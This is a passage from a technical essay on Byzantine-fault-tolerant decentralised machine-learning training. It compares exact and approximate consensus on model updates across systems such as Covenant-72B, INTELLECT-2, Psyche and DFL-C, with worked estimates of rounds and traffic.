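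The validator with the largest deposit publishes the list of contributors, and everyone follows it, so the participants reach this shared state without running a Byzantine agreement protocol on their updates. Validators also post scores to a blockchain, a shared ledger that depends on exact consensus, but it holds short records rather than gradients.

In *Covenant-72B*, the same team (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) scaled the method up to 72 billion parameters. They report that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round. Each needed at least eight high-end graphics processors. In each round, participants took 30 training steps on their own over 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. Communication therefore took about 5.5% of the time.

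The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The two models' training data differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of open participation. The run also included no controlled attack, and nobody knows how many participants were malicious or how hard they tried to disrupt training, so the final score does not show how many malicious participants the method can tolerate.

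### Checking the work instead of combining it robustly

Other operators do not let untrusted nodes compute model updates. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Untrusted nodes only generated the model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and trusted machines computed the updates.

Each node sent a short fingerprint of its internal calculations along with the text it generated. A trusted validator could recompute those calculations from the finished text up to 100 times faster than the node had generated it, because the validator could process all the words at once. Producing the fingerprints slowed the nodes by about 1%. Nodes did not know which of their answers the validator would check, so random checks could be enough to discourage cheating.

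Checking a gradient is harder. Psyche, the training network described in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, assigns some work to more than one node and compares the results. Even identical processors can produce slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order of additions. The nodes' models also differ slightly, since they exchange only compressed updates. Nous Research considers these differences too small to matter, but the network still needs a threshold for how similar honest results should be. A strict threshold would reject honest nodes, while a loose one would let attackers make small changes in every round. Nous Research calls a practical implementation "still an open problem". According to Lidin and colleagues, Psyche's 40-billion-parameter training run admitted only approved participants.

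Psyche's models agree approximately as a side effect of compression, with no proven limit on how far apart an attacker can push them. None of these systems has its participants run a Byzantine approximate agreement protocol on their updates.

If a node and a verifier disagree, Gensyn's *Verde* finds the first training step and then the first operation on which they differ, and referees recompute only that operation. The result is correct as long as at least one verifier is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But honest machines must produce identical results for the same calculation, which different hardware often does not do by default.

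Recomputation also requires access to the node's data. This is possible when everyone trains on public web text, but not when hospitals keep their records private. Even with access, a node that correctly computes a gradient from falsified records will pass the check.

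## Is exact consensus impractical for learning?

The usual case against exact consensus in training comes from a short passage by El-Mhamdi and colleagues. They argue that it is impossible in asynchronous networks, that even where it is possible it "would be prohibitive" for models with billions of parameters, and that learning does not need it anyway. The cost could be in time or in traffic, so the argument has four premises:

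- Exact consensus is impossible in an asynchronous network.
- It takes too many rounds.
- It takes too much communication for large models.
- Learning does not need it.

### Impossible in asynchronous networks

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem rules out only deterministic protocols. Randomised ones terminate with probability 1, and some suit training well. In an asynchronous common subset protocol, every node submits a vector, and all honest nodes output the same set of at least n − f submitted vectors. The nodes reliably broadcast their vectors, then use randomised one-bit agreement to decide which ones to include. If every node then applies the same rule to the set, the models stay identical.

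Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, used such a protocol to build DFL-C, a training system that runs exact consensus on the updates in every round. It makes no timing assumptions and needs n > 3f. The agreed set contains at least n − f updates, of which at most f are false, so honest updates are always in the majority. The nodes weight each update by how close it is to the others and how steady its sender has been over recent rounds.

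An experiment compared DFL-C with BALANCE, a method in which nodes average with their neighbours and may end up with different models. Ten nodes learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the Byzantine ones trained on false labels. With very uneven data, DFL-C reached 68% accuracy at every honest node. BALANCE averaged 55%, and its nodes ranged from 35% to 69%. However, each BALANCE node used information from only five neighbours, while DFL-C used updates from most of the network, so part of the gap may come from using more data rather than from exact agreement.

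Randomised agreement protocols need a common coin that nobody can predict, which takes some cryptographic setup, and no fixed number of rounds is always enough for them to finish. Both drawbacks support the premise that exact consensus is impractical, but an operator who accepts randomness in the training has little reason to reject it in the agreement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' own learning algorithm is randomised, with guarantees that hold on average, and it relies on a seed that all nodes share. That seed could not replace the coin, because an attacker who knew it in advance could time messages around it.

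### Too many rounds

Neither approach always takes fewer rounds. At D/ε = 1000, exact consensus takes 2 rounds and the 1986 algorithm takes 4 when 1 of 10 nodes is Byzantine, but they take 34 and 10 rounds when 33 of 100 are. These counts ignore message size, which matters for large models. Nodes send whole vectors in every round of approximate agreement, but only digests, votes and signatures in most rounds of the coded protocol of Nayak and colleagues.

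Suppose 100 nodes, up to 33 of them Byzantine, hold vectors of 2 gigabytes and can each send 20 gigabits per second, as in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' cluster. An exchange in which every node sends its vector to every other takes 79 seconds, so ten rounds of the 1986 algorithm take about 13 minutes. Exact agreement on all 100 vectors moves about as much data as four exchanges, so its data transfer takes 5.3 minutes. The protocol also runs two short agreements in sequence, which add 68 rounds of small messages. Even if each of these rounds takes a full second, the nodes finish in about six and a half minutes.

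With 1-megabyte vectors, however, approximate agreement is faster. Sending the vectors takes almost no time, so at one second per round, approximate agreement takes 10 seconds and exact consensus takes 71.

Whether exact consensus is practical also depends on how often the nodes need to agree. In the 72-billion-parameter run by Lidin and colleagues, participants train for 20 minutes between exchanges, so a 68-second delay would add about 6% to that time. If the nodes had to agree after every one-second training step, the same delay would make exact consensus impractical, unless the machines were close enough together to use much shorter deadlines.

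### Too much communication

We can check the claim about traffic for ten nodes, one of them possibly Byzantine, and a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. Each vector is 2 gigabytes, so a plain exchange, in which every node sends its vector to the nine others, moves 90 × 2 = 180 gigabytes.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithm agrees on gradients and then on parameters in every step. At step 1,000, the gradient agreement must shrink the spread by a factor of 2¹⁰. For n = 10 and f = 1, their formula for shrinking it by 2^N with MDA gives

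number of exchanges = ⌈2N × ln 2⌉,

which is 14 for the gradients (N = 10) and 2 for the parameters (N = 1). Sixteen exchanges move 2.88 terabytes. The formula rounds generously, however. Each exchange halves the spread, so 10 + 1 = 11 are enough, or 1.98 terabytes.

For exact agreement on all ten vectors, each node can send its vector to the others, and the nodes can then run Nayak and colleagues' protocol on what they received. For one sender, this takes

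1. 9 full copies of the vector, or 18 gigabytes;
2. up to 90 coded pieces, as every node that holds the vector sends each other node its piece;
3. another 90 pieces, as every node forwards its own piece to all the others.

Any nine pieces are enough to rebuild the vector, so each piece is a ninth of the vector's size, and 180 pieces take up 40 gigabytes. That brings the total to 58 gigabytes per sender and 580 gigabytes overall, 3.2 times as much as a plain exchange. In general, this ratio is 1 + 2n/(n − f), which stays below 4 whenever n > 3f.

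This protocol assumes a synchronous network and signatures, whereas the MDA figures above are for an asynchronous network. In a synchronous network, MDA can use all ten vectors instead of only nine, and each exchange then cuts the spread to a third. At step 1,000 it needs 7 + 1 = 8 exchanges, or 1.44 terabytes, which is still two and a half times as much data as exact agreement requires. By the same count, exact agreement requires less data from the ninth training step on.

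Exact agreement can require even less communication in an asynchronous network. Nayak and colleagues credit Cachin and Tessaro with a version of Bracha's reliable broadcast that sends coded pieces instead of whole vectors. The sender cuts its vector into ten coded pieces, any eight of which can rebuild it, and sends one to each node. Every node then forwards its piece to all the others. Each broadcast sends 99 pieces of 0.25 gigabytes, or about 25 gigabytes per sender and 248 in total. The nodes also vote on which broadcasts to include, but those votes are short. *Scalable Composition of Byzantine Agreements under Reorder Attacks* (2026) attributes the saving in its own broadcast to the same idea, since each transmission carries one piece and a proof whose length does not depend on the message.

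| Method, n = 10 and f = 1 | Network | Plain exchanges | Traffic per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain exchange | Either | 1 | 180 GB |
| MDA at step 1,000, published formula | Asynchronous | 16 | 2.88 TB |
| MDA at step 1,000, halving per exchange | Asynchronous | 11 | 1.98 TB |
| MDA at step 1,000 | Synchronous | 8 | 1.44 TB |
| Exact agreement on all ten vectors | Synchronous, with signatures | 3.2 | 580 GB |
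| Exact agreement on at least nine vectors | Asynchronous, randomised | 1.4 | 248 GB |

The rows for exact consensus exclude digests, proofs, signatures and votes. For ten nodes these should total a few megabytes at most, but they grow faster with n than the vector traffic. The table also excludes the time to encode and decode gigabytes of data, which could matter on fast links.

The result depends on how many exchanges the approximate method needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' variant for identically distributed data agrees only on parameters and only has to halve their spread, which one exchange of MDA does here. This variant moves 180 gigabytes per step, so exact agreement moves 1.4 or 3.2 times as much. Gossip methods also use one exchange per step. If a single exchange is enough, approximate agreement moves less data, but the difference is smaller than "prohibitive" suggests.

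Compression would help exact agreement more than repeated averaging. In Lidin and colleagues' work, participants send only 64 of every 4,096 entries in their updates. Exact agreement distributes each compressed vector once, unchanged. In repeated averaging, MDA's average of eight sparse vectors can have up to eight times as many non-zero entries as a single vector, so later exchanges must either carry more data or compress again, which adds error.

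Nobody seems to have measured exact agreement on vectors of this size. Li and colleagues timed it for 4 to 13 nodes with ResNet-sized updates, the largest about a twentieth of the 2 gigabytes assumed here. Agreement took seconds to tens of seconds, and the time grew with the number of nodes and the update size. They call this minimal compared with local training time. That is clearly true of their Raspberry Pi computers, which trained for one to four hours per round. But their graphics processors needed only 3 to 10 seconds, so agreement on a ResNet could take longer than training on them. They leave larger networks to future work.

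### Selection rules can jump

The equivalence theorem supports the premise that learning does not need exact consensus, since averaging agreement is enough. The best argument against this premise is that some rules use only a subset of the received vectors, and a tiny change in the inputs can change which vectors they select.

Krum, the older rule that Cambus and colleagues tested, is an example. In its original form, it requires n to be at least 2f + 3, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and selects the vector with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, suppose the honest nodes hold 0, 1, 9 and 10, and the Byzantine node sends 4.999 to one of them and 5.001 to another.

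| Value from the Byzantine node | Score of 1 | Score of 9 | Krum's output | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.999 | 16.992 | 17.008 | 1 | 4.9997 |
| 5.001 | 17.008 | 16.992 | 9 | 5.0003 |

The two nodes' lists differ by only 0.002 in one entry, but their outputs differ by 8. Making the lists closer does not help, because the outputs differ by this much whenever the two values of that entry fall on opposite sides of 5.

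Gillespie (2026) proves in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* that multi-Krum has the same problem. Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so replacing one of them with another vector moves the output by 1/m of the distance between the two. If m = 5 and the two vectors are 1 apart, the output jumps by 0.2. A larger m makes the jumps smaller, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) proves an upper bound on multi-Krum's error that also falls as m grows.

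Gillespie concludes that no tolerance is safe for such rules and that the nodes must hold exactly the same inputs. This is right if the nodes agree approximately on a list and then apply Krum to it. But they can also apply Krum first and then run approximate agreement on the results. In the example, this would bring the outputs 1 and 9 within any chosen ε of each other. Gillespie acknowledges that approximate agreement can limit the disagreement in this way but objects to the extra rounds.

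A selection rule can converge even if its output jumps. MDA's output can jump when two groups have nearly the same diameter, but MDA still converges because, with enough honest nodes, their results can never differ by more than a fixed fraction of the honest spread. Krum has no such guarantee. If two honest nodes hold 0, two hold 1, and the Byzantine node sends each honest node's value back to it, every honest node receives three copies of the value it holds, and repeating Krum changes nothing. The trimmed mean would move the nodes to 1/3 and 2/3. The geometric median of the minimum-diameter group, which Cambus and colleagues showed may never converge, fails in the same way as Krum.

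### Checking the work by recomputation

Identical models are easier to audit. If every honest node should hold the same parameters after step 500, the nodes can check this by comparing short hashes of the parameters, and an auditor with the training data and the agreed updates can recompute the step. The nodes cannot use hashes to check that two models are close, because changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash.

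In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer saves hashes of the model at regular checkpoints, and an auditor repeats the training. If their final hashes differ, a binary search over the checkpoints finds the step where the two runs diverged, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 steps. The method worked for training a ResNet with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million.

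Gensyn's Verde continues the search down to one operation, so the referee does about a hundredth of the work of running the model. But at least two machines have to do the whole computation, which at least doubles the total work.

Checking only a random sample of a node's operations takes less computation than checking all of them. For running models rather than training them, *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) distinguishes full recomputation, which gives an exact comparison, from sampling, which gives only a probability of detection. If a node falsifies 1% of its operations, checking 100 at random has about a 63% chance of catching it.

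Exact consensus on the inputs is not enough for any of this, because the rounding differences mentioned earlier can still give machines different results. In Gillespie's test with ten vectors, changing the order of addition altered 39 of the 45 sums used to measure the distances between them. Rounding the results does not reliably remove such differences. If one machine computes 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 0 and 1.

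Gillespie avoids the problem by converting every entry to a fixed-point number, a whole multiple of 1/65,536, and using only integer arithmetic. The conversion rounds entries much smaller than 1/65,536 to zero, so large models with tiny gradients might need a different scale. Rounding could also change which vectors multi-Krum selects when two scores are nearly tied, although this did not happen in any of 1,600 test cases.

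Auditing is also possible when nodes have different models. If nodes sign every message and log what they receive, an auditor can recompute each node's model exactly. Exact agreement makes auditing simpler and reduces the computation, because with ten different models the auditor has to repeat the aggregation ten times instead of once and check that the logs are complete.

### Training with a blockchain

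Blockchain-based training systems already combine large models with exact consensus on short records. In the system that Lidin and colleagues built on the Bittensor blockchain, the chain stores the validators' scores and the keys to each participant's cloud storage, and it provides a common clock. Participants must upload their updates during a short window at the end of each round, and everyone ignores updates that arrive outside it. The storage service timestamps each upload, so all participants can see which ones were late.

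Validators stake money that they can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and a consensus rule combines their scores. During the 72-billion-parameter run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the validator selected 16.9 of them on average. Recording its selection takes a few hundred bytes.

Other systems use the blockchain for more of the process. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes FLock, which replaces the trusted server with aggregation that others can audit. Participants deposit money, vote on contributions, and gain or lose money depending on how they behave.

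These designs show that exact consensus on short records can support training at a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that it can remove the need for trust. Participants in Lidin and colleagues' system depend on the cloud provider to keep the updates available and timestamp them correctly, and on the validator with the largest deposit to supply the list of contributors. If that validator sent different lists to different participants, their models could diverge. Putting a hash of the list on the chain would expose this with very little overhead.

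Even here, the check for matching models allows some tolerance. Each participant reports two values from every tensor (block of parameters) in its model, and the validator compares them with its own. Every update changes each parameter by a fixed amount, so the average difference shows roughly how many steps the participant is out of sync. In practice, the system accepts a difference of up to three steps.

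### Agreeing on a set without ordering it

An aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean gives the same result whatever order the vectors arrive in, so training can skip the step in which a blockchain orders its records. *Falcon* (2025) keeps that step separate. An asynchronous common subset gives every node the same set of blocks, and a later stage sorts them.

Gillespie proposes skipping the agreement stage as well:

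1. Each node signs its vector together with the round number and sends it to the others, and all nodes pass on whatever they receive. A node's state is the set of everything it has seen, so duplicates and the order of arrival make no difference.
2. If a node signs two different vectors for the same round, the two signatures prove that it cheated. Anyone can check this proof without a vote. The proof spreads like any other message, and every node that has it ignores the cheater permanently.
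3. Each node applies multi-Krum to the remaining vectors in integer arithmetic and uses hashes of the vectors to break ties.

Two nodes that have received the same messages compute bit-for-bit identical results. If proof of cheating arrives late, they recompute and their results match again. Gillespie tested this with ten simulated nodes, three of them Byzantine, and vectors of 200 numbers. When he split the network into three parts, each part got a different result, but all ten nodes had the same result after he reconnected them. He did not measure speed or network traffic.

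The method needs a fixed list of known identities, since an excluded attacker could otherwise return under a new one. It also needs every message between honest nodes to arrive eventually. If someone steals an honest node's key and signs two vectors with it, the other nodes permanently exclude that node.

The main limitation for training is that a node cannot determine when a round's set of vectors is complete. If it has received nine out of ten, the tenth may be late or may never arrive. If one node proceeds with nine and another waits for the tenth, they start the next step from different models. Gillespie acknowledges that his guarantee covers a single round and leaves closing the round to another mechanism.

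That other mechanism has to do most of what consensus does. If the nodes could always settle on the same final set of at least n − f vectors, with n > 3f, they could reach exact consensus on any question by submitting their inputs as vectors and outputting the most common value in the set. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem therefore applies to closing the round, so the nodes need either randomness or a timing assumption. Simple deadlines are not enough, because a Byzantine node can time its vector to reach some nodes just before the deadline and others just after.

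Gillespie's method is still useful. The nodes still have to agree, but only on which signed vectors belong to the round, so they can run the agreement on hashes while the vectors spread in the background.

### Smooth rules and repeated contraction

The argument against requiring exact agreement is that a suitable rule keeps small differences small. *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* (2026) proves that if two lists of n numbers differ by a total of s, their trimmed means differ by at most s/(n − 2f). With n = 10 and f = 1, if each entry differs by at most ε, the trimmed means differ by at most 1.25ε. The tightest bound is ε, because raising every entry by ε raises the trimmed mean by exactly ε, and raising some entries by less cannot raise it further.

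Clipping is also smooth. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) shows that when nodes limit values to an interval and then average them, shifting the interval's centre changes the result by at most the size of the shift.

Smoothness alone does not keep models close over a long training run. Two models 0.01 apart compute slightly different gradients, and when the loss is non-convex, those gradients can push them further apart. Plain gradient descent with a small learning rate avoids this drift when the loss is convex, but *Dangerous Liaisons* finds that the trimmed mean can destroy the property that prevents it. This supports Gillespie's concern that without a server, small differences could build up from round to round.

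The agreement on parameters in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithm prevents such a build-up by at least halving the gap in every step.

A small gap between models may still matter once they are in use. Li and colleagues consider groups of machines that jointly identify a target, where different models could give conflicting answers. A classifier's answer, like Krum's output, can change abruptly, so two nearly equal models can disagree about a borderline image. Identical models would prevent such disagreements only if the machines also received identical images, which separate cameras never produce.

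Operators can also combine the two approaches. *Proof-of-Data* (2025) separates training from consensus, so nodes can learn from one another's partial results before the whole network has agreed. In the ten-node example, the nodes could use one plain exchange per step and agree exactly on their parameters every 100 steps. The exact agreements would add 5.8 gigabytes per step on average, or about 3% more traffic. Each one would make the models identical again and give auditors a common checkpoint to start from.

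### How far each premise holds

Exact Byzantine consensus is impossible in asynchronous networks if the protocol is deterministic. This is no reason to avoid randomised protocols, which Li and colleagues have already used for training.

Exact consensus takes too many rounds to be practical for large groups with many possible faults when the vectors are small or the steps are short. The number of rounds is not a barrier for small groups, and it may not be one for large vectors, even when exact consensus takes several times as many rounds as approximate consensus.

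The claim that exact agreement needs too much communication is false when exact agreement is compared with El-Mhamdi and colleagues' own algorithm for differing data, which moves more data after the first few steps. Exact agreement does need more communication than methods with only one exchange per step, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 in the ten-node example.

The claim that learning does not need exact consensus is the best supported of the four, provided that the aggregation rule contracts the spread among honest nodes' values and the nodes keep pulling their parameters together. The claim does not apply to operators who want to compare models by their hashes, or who use a rule like Krum without a further round of agreement. These operators also need identical inputs and reproducible arithmetic.
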